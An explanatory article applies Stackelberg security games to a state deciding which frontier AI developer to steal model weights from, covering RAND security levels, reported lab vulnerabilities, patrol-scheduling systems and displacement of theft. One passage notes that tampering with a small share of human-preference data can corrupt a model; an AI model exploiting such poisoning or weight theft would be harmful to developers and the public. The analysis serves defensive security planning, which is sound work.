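# Stackelberg security games applied to a state attacker choosing among AI developers

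## AI developers, their models and the states that might steal them

A few frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They spend very large sums on each model, which is stored as a set of files that a thief could copy. Several governments have the means to try. A state that wants such a model may not care much whose it gets, so if one developer defends itself well, the state can turn to another. How much one company's extra security reduces theft overall is therefore a question for game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The usual tool is the Stackelberg security game, in which defenders commit to their protections first and an attacker observes them before choosing its targets.

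### Model weights and what a copy is worth

A trained AI model is, for practical purposes, a very long list of numbers called weights. Training starts with roughly random values and adjusts them until the model performs well on a huge body of data. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes of storage, which RAND considered an advantage for the defender because a file that large is harder to copy unnoticed.

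Training a model costs far more than running it, and a thief who has the weights pays only to run it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. It put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

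Money is probably the smaller attraction for a state. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares a stolen weight file with a stolen idea about how to train models. The file gives its holder a working capability immediately, without any research. The idea may be useful for several generations of models, but only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to act on it. A government whose own industry lags would presumably be more certain to benefit from the file, though it would still need enough computing power to run the model at a useful scale.

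A state that steals a model's weights also avoids most of its safeguards, because many of a commercial model's protections are outside the weights, in filters that block dangerous requests and systems that watch for abuse. For example, according to a security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), tests before release showed that Anthropic's 2026 model Mythos 5 was a marked advance in offensive hacking, and Anthropic offers it by invitation only. Fable 5, the public version, has identical weights and broader filters, so a state that stole its weights would have Mythos 5.

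Stealing a model's weights means copying them, so the thief, unlike a saboteur, gains a model and leaves the owner's intact. The developer loses exclusive control of the model and perhaps some business, and other people may suffer from what the state does with its copy, but neither harm need match what the copy is worth to the state. The developer may not notice the theft, because nothing goes missing, and it cannot take the copy back. A second theft of the same model adds almost nothing, because the state can duplicate the copy it already has. Developers that publish their weights can be left out of the problem because, as RAND observes, nobody gains by guarding particular copies of a public file.

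### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

RAND based its 2024 study largely on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The study sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop the attacker class with the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions, including the staff and money RAND assigns to a single operation in each class.

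| Class | Typical attackers | Staff and time | Budget, up to | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person with some professional skill, several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | SL3 |
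| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, for their top priorities | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | SL5 |

RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment. Insiders have much less money and expertise than a syndicate, but they start with access.

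State operations fall mainly into OC4 and OC5, which differ in size and number. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only the few operations that a state gives its highest priority. There are far fewer than 100 frontier developers, so a leading state could mount an OC4 operation against every one of them if it were willing to divert capacity from its other targets. It would have to choose which developers to target with OC5 operations.

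Each budget covers one operation and excludes the infrastructure, tools and access that a state has built up over decades. RAND warns that one more attack costs such a state much less than developing the full capability. Spending the budgeted sum also doesn't guarantee success, so the budgets are not prices for a successful attack. The classes mark points along a continuum of resources, and a real operation may fall between them.

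The security levels are defined even more loosely. A system at SL4 can "likely thwart most standard operations" by leading institutions. The claim for SL5 is weaker, since it requires only that one could plausibly say the system stops most top-priority operations. Neither definition gives the probability that a security game needs, so anyone who assigns a chance of success to SL4 is relying on their own judgement. The experts nearly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but were far apart at the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others held that no system could be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation.

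RAND makes clear that the upper security levels are expensive. Each level includes the requirements of those below it. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. From SL4 upwards, a developer gives up much productivity and convenience. At SL5, it would keep its weights, except those in use for customers, on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community, and that some of the necessary measures might need about five years of work. A developer that decides to harden against a state is therefore making a long and expensive commitment that its rivals may not make.

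### Where security stood in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers, including Chinese ones. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below security level three (SL3) on the RAND scale, according to Faisal's summary of the story, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026). Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts them below SL3. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the US National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves, told the Financial Times that neither was fully at SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought that the companies' spending on security did not match what they say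 about risk, and that the law should oblige them to do more.

Whether a developer is at level three or just below it matters little here, because level three defences are designed for criminal syndicates and insiders, one class of attacker below a standard state operation.

Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to the exact grade, since an outside reviewer can miss both defences and weaknesses, but it does not undermine the main finding, which Anthropic had already conceded. Reuters could not independently verify the Financial Times report.

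Anthropic made the concession in its own risk report, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates to 14 August 2026. According to the summary of the weight-security appendix in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company designed its current protections against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage. They do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the standard needed to protect against these attackers. The admission about its own defences is credible because the company has an incentive to sound reassuring. Its claim about rivals is an informed opinion, since it cannot inspect their systems any more than RAND could inspect Anthropic's.

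Anthropic also expects the problem to get worse, for three reasons. New computing capacity comes from providers of uneven security, which gives an attacker more places to try. Models are improving faster than defences mature. Developers are also checking their customers more strictly and obstructing distillation, the training of a rival model on another model's outputs, which US agencies attribute to China-based companies (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). As those routes become harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. Anthropic evidently expects attackers to switch methods when one becomes harder, which is the same reasoning that leads an attacker to switch developers.

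The companies have started to act on the threat. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has been recruiting from the CIA. The article also cites the chief executive of the intelligence firm Strider, who thinks spies now go after large technology companies "in the same way" as they do countries.

### The record of known thefts

No state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier model. The International AI Safety Report 2026 states that no confirmed case was known as of December 2025, and the press accounts of December 2026 describe exposure but report no theft. In the closest recent incident, in April 2026, contractors at outside firms that label data for Anthropic obtained unauthorised access to several of its models, including a preview version of Mythos, for roughly two weeks. They could use the models but did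 not reach the weights, and Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. These leaks confirm that nobody can recall weights once they are out. But both put a model into general circulation, whereas a state might quietly acquire a copy for itself, so they don't show how a state would choose among developers.

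The lack of a confirmed theft is not very reassuring. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND adds that most intruders of this kind remain in a system for years before anyone discovers them. A theft that leaves the original untouched would be easier to miss than most. The public record therefore cannot be used to estimate how often attempts on frontier developers succeed, so a numerical model has to start from assumed figures.

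### The vocabulary of game theory

The following figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Three developers, A, B and C, each own one frontier model. A state would value a copy of A's model at 100, B's at 80 and C's at 50, in arbitrary units. An attack would succeed with probability 0.5 at A or B and 0.6 at C.

A *player* is anyone whose choices affect the outcome, which here means the state and the three developers. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. The state's payoff is 100 if it steals A's model and 0 if it fails, leaving aside for now what it spends on the attempt. A's payoff from the theft is a separate number, and there is no reason to set it at minus 100, because A still has its model.

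The *expected value* of a choice is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Attacking A gives the state 100 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 50. The same calculation gives 40 for B and 30 for C. This expected value, the target's value multiplied by the chance of success, is called the *attack gain*.

A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what everyone else is doing. For a state with a single attempt, the best response is to attack A. Suppose A then strengthens its defences and cuts an attack's chance of success to 0.2. The attack gain at A falls to 20, and the best response is now to attack B, where the gain is 40, even though the state still values A's model most.

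An *equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, in which each choice is a best response to the others, so no player can do better by changing only their own. The state's attack on A was a best response to the original defences. The figures don't show whether those defences were also best responses, because that depends on what security costs each developer and what each would lose from a theft.

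## How a leader-follower security game works

The leader-follower game began as a model of two competing firms. One firm, the *leader*, decides first, and the other, the *follower*, observes that decision before responding. In a security game, the defender leads and the attacker follows. The standard version has a single defender, responsible for every target, and an attacker who strikes once. Frontier developers don't fit this version because each defends only itself. But the single-defender game gives the best result that any division of the same amount of protection could achieve, so it is a useful benchmark for the results of separate companies.

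### Targets, coverage and payoffs

*Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) sets out a compact form of the game that later work has generally adopted. The defender has a list of targets and a smaller number of identical resources, such as patrols, each of which can protect one target at a time. The defender may assign them at random, drawing a new assignment each day. A target's coverage is the probability that a resource is assigned to it. An attack fails if the target has a resource assigned to it that day.

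*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, by Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, gives an example that amounts to two patrols guarding three buildings. Each day the patrols choose at random, with equal probability, between guarding the first and second buildings and guarding the second and third. The coverage probabilities of the three buildings are therefore 0.5, 1 and 0.5. An attacker who watches for long enough learns these probabilities and will leave the second building alone, but it cannot learn by watching which of the other two will be unguarded tomorrow.

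Each target has four payoffs, one for each player if the attacker strikes while the target is covered and one for each if it is uncovered. Kiekintveld and colleagues give this illustration:

| | Target covered | Target uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | 5 | −20 |
| Attacker | −10 | 30 |

If the coverage is *c*, the attacker's expected payoff from striking this target is −10*c* + 30(1 − *c*), or 30 − 40*c*. The defender's is 5*c* − 20(1 − *c*), or 25*c* − 20. With a coverage of 0.5, the attacker expects 10 and the defender −7.5. At 0.75 the attacker expects 0, so it would have no reason to attack if it could choose not to.

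The model assumes that extra coverage at a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker whenever that target is attacked. One side's gain need not equal the other's loss, which suits the theft of model weights, where the two can differ.

A stronger assumption is that the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether that target is covered. This makes large games solvable. With 100 targets and 10 patrols there are about 17 trillion possible assignments, but the defender needs to choose only 100 coverage probabilities, one for each target. As long as each probability is between 0 and 1 and they add up to the number of patrols, some random choice among assignments will produce them.

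Coverage means something slightly different for an AI developer, because a company's defences are not randomly reassigned among companies each day as patrols are among targets. Here, a coverage of 0.5 means that half of all attacks of a given kind would fail. The arithmetic is the same, but the defender loses some of the benefit of secrecy. An attacker cannot know today where a patrol will be tomorrow, but a state can find an existing unpatched flaw during reconnaissance, which may raise its chance of success from 0.5 to nearly 1.

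### Why it pays to commit

A game with two choices for each player shows how moving first can be an advantage, even though it gives away information. Each cell of the table gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Suppose both choose at the same time. Top is better for the leader whatever the follower does, since 2 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 3. The follower can work this out, so it plays left, which gives it 1 instead of 0 and leaves the leader with 2.

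Now suppose the leader commits to bottom and the follower sees this. The follower's best response is right, which gives the follower 2 and the leader 3. The leader gains by giving up top, because the follower played left because it expected top. The commitment must be binding for this to work. If the leader could still change its move after the follower had settled on right, it would switch to top for a payoff of 4, and a follower who foresaw this would play left.

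The leader can do better still by committing to a mixture. Suppose it plays top with probability *p* and bottom otherwise. The follower then expects *p* from left and 2(1 − *p*) from right, so right is at least as good as left when *p* is no more than 2/3. While the follower plays right, the leader expects 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + *p*, so it wants *p* to be as high as possible with the follower still playing right. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) makes this point with an even mixture, which gives the leader 3.5. At *p* = 2/3, the leader gets 11/3, or about 3.67.

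Committing to a single action can also go badly. A rock-paper-scissors player who announces rock will lose to paper, and an airport that searches the same road every Monday has much the same problem. Kiekintveld and colleagues cite a known result in game theory that being able to commit to a mixture of actions, each with a set probability, never leaves the leader worse off in equilibrium. The defender should therefore fix the probabilities, let the attacker learn them, and keep secret only which action is drawn.

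In most simple security games, a defender can choose the right coverage without knowing whether the attacker is watching. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the defender's best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy when both sides move simultaneously, provided that a resource assigned to a group of targets could also be assigned to any part of that group. The proof fails once the attacker can strike several targets at the same time, which is a serious limitation here because a leading state can run many operations at once.

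### Strong Stackelberg equilibrium

The usual solution of these games is the *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*. It consists of a set of coverage probabilities for the defender and a rule for which target the attacker strikes under each coverage it might see. The rule must always pick a target with the highest expected payoff for the attacker and break ties in the defender's favor. The defender's coverage must maximize the defender's expected payoff given this rule.

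The game needs a rule for ties between targets because the defender's own optimisation produces them. Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge (2018) explain in *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders* that if one target were strictly the most attractive, the defender could move some protection there from other targets without changing the attacker's choice. The defender gains from each such move, so it continues until another target is equally attractive.

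An enemy has no obvious reason to break ties in the defender's favour, but the two-by-two game shows why assuming that it does is mostly harmless. At *p* = 2/3 the follower is indifferent between left and right, and if it chose left out of spite, the leader would get only 5/3. But the leader can play top with probability 0.66 instead. The follower then strictly prefers right, and the leader gets 3.66, slightly less than the 11/3 it would get from a favourable tie-break.

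The opposite assumption, that the attacker always breaks ties against the defender, gives the *weak* equilibrium, which may not exist. In the same game, the leader would want *p* to be as close to 2/3 as possible without reaching it, but there is always a closer number (0.666 is better than 0.66, for example). With favourable tie-breaking, the problem has an exact solution. Gan and colleagues reject that assumption for games with several defenders, who may disagree about which target they would like the attacker to choose.

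### Levelling the defence

Protection is wasted on a target that the attacker doesn't want to strike, at least until the better targets become less attractive. Kiekintveld and colleagues based an algorithm, ORIGAMI, on this observation. It finds the best coverage by making targets equally attractive to the attacker, one after another.

This example uses the three invented developers from the previous section, whose models are worth 100, 80 and 50 to the state. A failed attack is worth nothing, and the existing coverage is 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, or 1.4 units in total. In this example, a single planner can redistribute all 1.4 units.

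The planner starts with no coverage, so the state's gain from an attack equals the value of the model. A is the most attractive target, at 100. Covering A with probability 0.2 reduces the gain from attacking it to 80, the same as B. The planner then has to cover A and B together, because adding coverage to only one would send the state to the other. Reducing both to 50, the same as C, takes coverage of 0.5 at A and 0.375 at B. This uses 0.875 units in total and leaves 0.525.

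All three targets now tie, and the planner divides the remaining coverage so that they stay tied. A's model is worth twice as much as C's, so the same coverage cuts the gain twice as much at A, and A needs only half as much coverage for the same reduction. The planner therefore adds coverage in the ratio 1/100 to 1/80 to 1/50. The remaining 0.525 units lower all three gains by about 12.4, to 37.6.

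| Stage | Coverage at A | Coverage at B | Coverage at C | Units used | State's highest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A level with B | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 80 |
| A and B level with C | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.875 | 50 |
| All units used | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 1.40 | 37.6 |

ORIGAMI normally stops, as here, when the coverage runs out. It also stops if some target reaches a coverage of 1, because the planner cannot then make that target any less attractive. This matters if the attacker gains something even from a failed attack. Suppose that a state that failed to get A's weights would always get training secrets worth 60. Even perfect coverage at A would leave it a gain of 60. The planner would need a coverage of only 0.25 at B to match this and none at C, and the remaining 0.15 units could not reduce the state's best gain any further.

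Gan and colleagues picture the same calculation as pouring water into connected tanks. Each tank is a target, and the water in it is that target's coverage. The more valuable the target, the lower the tank's floor, and a higher water level means a lower gain for the attacker. C's tank is twice as wide as A's, so it takes twice as much water to raise its level by the same amount. Water collects first in A, flows into B when it reaches the height of B's floor, and finally flows into C. The water level is always the same in every tank that has water in it.

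The height of the surface, *u*, is the attacker's expected payoff from every target that gets some coverage, and it determines how much coverage each target gets. If a target is worth *v* to the attacker when uncovered and *w* when covered, its coverage is (*v* − *u*)/(*v* − *w*), or zero if *v* is below *u*. In the example *w* is zero, so the coverage is 1 − *u*/*v*. The three coverages sum to 1.4, so 3 − 0.0425*u* = 1.4 and *u* = 37.6.

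No other division of the 1.4 units can reduce the state's gain below 37.6. To lower the gain at one developer below that level, the planner would have to take coverage from another. The gain there would rise above 37.6, and the state would attack that developer instead.

### What levelling achieves and what it assumes

Before the planner intervened, the state's best option was to attack A for a gain of 50. Levelling cuts this gain by a quarter without adding any coverage. This is possible because, as the table shows, 0.875 units are enough to hold the state to 50, so the other 0.525 of the existing 1.4 units, more than a third, did nothing against an attacker with one attempt. Levelling also works better than A's own decision to harden, which adds 0.3 units of coverage and still leaves the state a gain of 40 at B.

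The political scientist Robert Powell arrived at the same principle in a 2007 study of how a government should spend a limited budget on protecting sites from terrorists. In Powell's model, the government spends money to lower an attack's chance of success at each site, which is closer to a developer's security spending than moving patrols around. The best allocation is a *minmax*, meaning that it makes the attacker's largest expected gain from any site as small as possible. The government doesn't have to guess how likely each site is to be attacked, because the attacker's choice follows from the allocation.

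The planner's own losses never enter the calculation. The levelled defence already makes C as attractive to the state as A and B, so a planner who would rather lose C's model doesn't need to leave it open as bait. It can reduce the coverage there very slightly, and the state will go to C and still face some resistance.

Steering the attack this way requires precise knowledge of how the state values each model. Suppose that the theft of any model does the same harm. The planner would then prefer an attack on A to one on C, because under the levelled defence the chance of success is 38% at A and 75% at C. Lowering A's coverage from 0.624 to 0.62 makes A the state's best target, since the state gains 38 there and 37.6 elsewhere. But if the state values C's model at 52 instead of 50, its gain at C is about 39 and it attacks C. A 4% error in one valuation therefore roughly doubles the chance of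 theft. The error affects the limit on the state's gain much less than it affects the planner's control over where the attack comes.

The calculation also assumes that coverage costs the same everywhere. This is reasonable for patrols but doubtful for developers, since each step up RAND's scale of security levels is harder than the one before. Raising A's coverage from 0.5 to 0.62 might well cost more than C would save by falling from 0.4 to 0.25. C would probably object too, because the change raises an attacker's chance of stealing its model from 60% to 75%. A single planner could overrule C, but AI companies have no such planner and each decides on its own security.

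### Airports, flights and ports

Security agencies have used these games to plan real patrols. In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to choose when and where to set up vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport. In November they began using it to plan patrols by bomb-sniffing dogs in the terminals as well. The airport had eight terminals and 60 to 70 million passengers a year, far more than the police could watch continuously. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) reports that the checkpoints ARMOR scheduled had inspected 285,589 vehicles by January 2009.

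Security experts estimated ARMOR's payoffs from factors such as passenger numbers and the publicity an attacker might gain. ARMOR also allowed for several types of attacker. If the police thought there was a 20% chance of facing a well-financed group and an 80% chance of facing an amateur, ARMOR weighted its calculations accordingly. A game with this kind of uncertainty about the attacker is called a *Bayesian* Stackelberg game. It would let a defender of AI models account for not knowing which state might attack or what that state wants.

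The US Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on passenger flights, had a much larger problem. American airlines flew about 27,000 domestic and 2,000 international flights a day, and marshals can board only flights that leave from where they are. A related program, IRIS, randomises the marshals' schedules. The service began using it in October 2009, in a limited trial on international flights. One test covered 2,571 flights in a week, which would have required users to enter 10,284 separate payoffs. Users instead rated general attributes of flights, which took 114 entries.

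The US Coast Guard followed with PROTECT, which randomises boat patrols around the important sites in a port. It went into use in Boston in April 2011. PROTECT also dropped the assumption that the attacker always picks the best target.

There is little evidence that any of this stops attacks. Los Angeles police recorded 30 drug offences at checkpoints in 2008, compared with 4 in the 15 months before ARMOR, and firearms violations rose too. But Jain and colleagues warn that the number of checkpoints also varied, and the system was not designed to catch smugglers. In simulations with the airport's payoffs, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule did better than six teams spread evenly at random, scoring 1.11 against −1.47. This shows how much levelling can save if the model of the attacker is right, which the simulation assumes. Jain and colleagues did not run a long controlled trial, partly because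 adversaries would react to a strategy that kept changing.

The agencies kept using the programs, which is better evidence that the programs were practical than that they were effective. In all three cases, an authority could move its resources from one target to another, and AI security has no such authority.

### Uses proposed for AI in 2026

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) suggests three uses of similar games for AI. Milind Tambe, one of its four authors, also worked on ARMOR and IRIS.

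One use of these games is to protect training data. Developers often train models on human judgements about which answers are better, and a dishonest contributor can corrupt this data. Kim and colleagues cite work in which tampering with 1–5% of such data noticeably changed a model's outputs. A developer cannot recheck everything, so it would commit to a random auditing policy that focuses on the most influential data. Kim and colleagues concede that a saboteur would never see the whole policy, but argue that a policy that works against a fully informed attacker should also work against a less informed one.

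The game could also help allocate the people and programs that test a model before release. Coding errors may be more common than medical errors but less harmful, so testers should not simply go where they will find the most failures. After release, a company with several models could use the game to decide which model should handle each task, assuming that problems will occur where the assigned model is weakest.

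Kim and colleagues do not solve a game for any of these proposals. They identify the payoffs as a major obstacle, since nobody has good estimates of how much harm a corrupted piece of data or a missed failure would do. In each proposal, one organisation divides its own effort among its own targets, as the airport police did.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) does solve a game, but a different one. The leader is an AI developer with a new model that is good at finding software flaws. The developer decides how long to give only defenders access before releasing the model to everyone. Defenders and attackers then race. The defender must find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the patch.

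Giving both sides a better model at the same time does not help the defender much, because the defender's path is longer. Landolt and colleagues calculate that as the shared model improves from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's losses hardly change. Giving defenders the new model first helps more. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start is 24 weeks, which brings the frequency of attacks back to 0.27.

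The 24-week figure deserves little weight, because the cost of delay is an assumption and the success rates are estimates by a language model playing five different security experts. The preference for some head start is more robust, holding in 80–95% of the runs in which Landolt and colleagues varied the estimated success rates.

Their result depends on the developer's ability to keep the model from attackers during those weeks. If a state stole the weights on the first day, it would have the new model as early as the defenders, and they would have no head start against it. Landolt and colleagues do not model theft, and they leave competition between developers to future work. Neither their game nor the proposals of Kim and colleagues include a state that chooses which of several developers to steal from.

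## Total theft when one developer hardens

In the simplest game where a state chooses among developers, the state can make only one attack and only one developer can change its defences. In the invented example, the state starts by attacking developer A, which then hardens while B and C do nothing. The reduction in theft depends more on how attractive B already was than on how well A defends itself.

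### The most that one developer can save

Let *F* be the state's highest expected gain from attacking any one developer before hardening, *S* the second highest, and *H* the expected gain from attacking the top developer after it hardens. After the hardening, the state either attacks the same developer for *H* or switches to the second developer for *S*, whichever is larger. Its expected gain therefore falls by *F* − max(*H*, *S*).

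As long as *H* is above *S*, the state keeps attacking the same developer, and its gain falls by as much as *H* does. Once *H* drops below *S*, the state moves to the second-best target, whose defences have not changed, and further hardening does not reduce its gain. Hardening one developer can therefore reduce the state's gain by at most *F* − *S*, the gap between the best target and the next.

In the example this gap is only 10, since the attack gains are 50 at A and 40 at B. Hardening A cuts an attack's chance of success there to 0.2, which lowers the state's gain from attacking A by 30. The state attacks B instead and loses 10.

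*Displacement* is the state's move to B because A hardened. Hardening A would be expected to reduce theft by some amount if the state stayed put, and the *displacement share* is the fraction of that reduction lost because the state moves. It equals (*S* − *H*)/(*F* − *H*) when *H* is below *S*, and zero otherwise. Here it is 20/30, or two thirds.

| Chance of success at A after hardening | Attack gain at A | Saving if the state stayed | Actual saving | Displacement share |
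|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 1/2 |
| 0.20 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 4/5 |

Cutting the chance of success against A to 0.4 reduces total theft as much as a perfect defence would. The displacement share keeps rising below that point only because A is adding protection that has no effect on the total. A high share means that anyone who looked at A alone would overestimate the benefit of hardening, in this case by a factor of three, but it doesn't mean that hardening has made things worse.

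In this game, hardening a developer that is not the state's best target does not reduce theft. If only B had hardened, cutting the chance of a successful attack on it to 0.2, the state would still have attacked A for a gain of 50.

### Displacement and deterrence

So far, the state always attacks some developer. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) starts with the same kind of attacker, but later gives it an opportunity cost, *K*, and assumes that it attacks only if its best expected gain is more than *K*. This cost includes the resources an attack uses, possible retaliation or loss of foreign aid, and the value of whatever else the attacker could have done. *Deterrence* means that no target is worth attacking any more.

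Suppose that *K* is 45. The state initially attacks A, because the gain of 50 is more than 45. After A hardens, the best remaining gain is 40, so the state gives up and all three developers are safe. If *K* is 35, the state attacks B after A hardens. It gives up only once B hardens too, since C offers only 30.

Deterrence can prevent more theft than displacement even when it reduces the state's payoff by less. With *K* at 45, the state was only 5 better off attacking A than doing something else, so when A's hardening deters it, its payoff falls by only 5. With no opportunity cost, the state attacks B instead, and its payoff falls by 10. Deterrence cuts the expected number of thefts from 0.5 to zero, while displacement to B leaves it at 0.5.

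A government can also raise *K* directly, for example by threatening sanctions. This makes every developer a less attractive target, so it cannot push the attacker from one to another. Bier recommends such measures particularly when there are too many valuable targets to protect individually, which is not really the case with frontier developers. Sanctions and similar measures might still be useful if hardening proves too slow or too expensive.

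Whether an outcome counts as deterrence depends on which targets the model includes. Bier's *K* includes the value of attacking some other defender. A state that gives up on A, B and C might go after a chip designer or a developer in another country, which would count as displacement in a model that included those targets.

### Four measures of theft

"Total theft" can mean the expected number of successful thefts, the value the state expects to gain, the loss to the developers, or the harm to third parties, such as the victims of a cyberattack carried out with a stolen model. These measures would rise and fall together if all models were alike, but in general they don't.

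Another example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose that A would lose 100 if its model were stolen, B 120 and C 40, perhaps because B's business depends most on keeping its model exclusive. Third parties would suffer harm of 100 if the state stole A's model, 60 if it stole B's and 150 if it stole C's, which is the least capable overall but unusually good at biology. The table shows what the state does as first A and then B hardens, each cutting the chance of a successful theft to 0.2.

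| | Original defences | A hardened | A and B hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer attacked | A | B | C |
| Expected number of thefts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| State's expected gain | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Developers' expected loss | 50 | 60 | 24 |
| Expected harm to third parties | 50 | 30 | 90 |

After A hardens, the number of thefts stays the same, the state gains less, the developers lose more and third parties suffer less. When B then hardens, the number of thefts rises because C is the easiest developer to rob. The harm to third parties triples, though the state's gain still falls.

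When one developer hardens, the state's gain is the only one of the four measures that is certain not to rise. Hardening makes one of the state's options worse and none better, so its best option cannot improve. The other three measures depend on which developer the state attacks next, and the state doesn't consider them when it chooses. Deterring the state from attacking at all reduces all four measures, because nothing is stolen.

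Bier concludes from this that a target can be "too secure". If the aim is to limit the developers' losses, A's hardening to 0.2 is a mistake, because it sends the state to B, where the expected loss is 60. Stopping at 0.41 would have been better, because the state's expected gain at A would be 41, just enough to keep it there, and the expected loss would also be 41. Bier suggests that occasional small attacks might even be a sign that a defence is working, because the attacker has not moved on to something worse.

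Third parties would prefer the opposite. They can expect harm of 30 if the state attacks B, but 41 if it attacks A with a 0.41 chance of success. The law article *"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime* makes a general case for such displacement. Crimes that are the same in law can do very different amounts of harm, and the people whom a crime would hurt most tend to take the most precautions, so shifting the crime to somebody else may reduce the total harm.

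This could apply to AI if the developers with the most dangerous models also had the best security. There is some reason to expect that, because developers' safety policies call for stronger protection as a model's dangerous abilities increase. But a developer's precautions presumably depend on what it would itself lose from a theft, and a model that matters little to its owner, like C's, could do great harm if stolen.

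### What A gains and what everyone gains

Hardening cuts A's expected loss from 50 to zero because the state now targets B instead. The state's expected payoff falls by only 10, while B's expected loss rises from zero to 60. The harm to B is an *externality*, an effect of A's decision that falls on others rather than on A. If B valued its model at 80, as the state does, B's expected loss would rise by 40, and the developers' combined expected loss would fall by 10 instead of rising by 10.

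A would spend up to 50 on this hardening. The three developers acting as one would spend no more than 10 on it, or nothing if a theft cost B 120. Bier gives the example of a technology that makes buildings invulnerable but is so expensive that only owners of buildings with more than 100 storeys install it. Terrorists then attack buildings of 99 storeys. The owners of the tallest buildings gain a great deal but society gains very little, so Bier sees no good case for a public subsidy.

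Economists had noticed the problem in burglary long before. Clotfelter (1978), in *Private security and the public safety*, argued that one potential victim's reasons to prevent crime may differ from those of potential victims as a group. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, built a more detailed model in which many identical households each choose how much to spend on protection, and thieves choose how much effort to put into burglary. Each household wants to minimise its spending plus its expected loss, which is the probability of a burglary multiplied by the amount a burglar would take.

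Shavell separates three benefits of protection. It can reduce what a thief takes once inside, send the thief to another house, or reduce total burglary by making it less profitable. Window bars can do the first two, while a safe that nobody can see from the street can only limit the loss. A single household ignores the effect on total burglary because one house among thousands hardly changes it.

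| Who decides | Benefits that count |
|---|---|
| One household, hidden precautions | Smaller loss in a burglary |
| One household, visible precautions | Smaller loss; the thief goes elsewhere |
| All households together | Smaller loss; less burglary overall |
| Society, as Shavell defines its interest | Less burglary overall |

Households therefore spend more on visible precautions than on hidden ones, and less on hidden ones than they would all agree to spend together. By that standard, they spend too much on visible precautions if sending thieves next door is worth more to each household than the general reduction in burglary would be, and too little if it is worth less.

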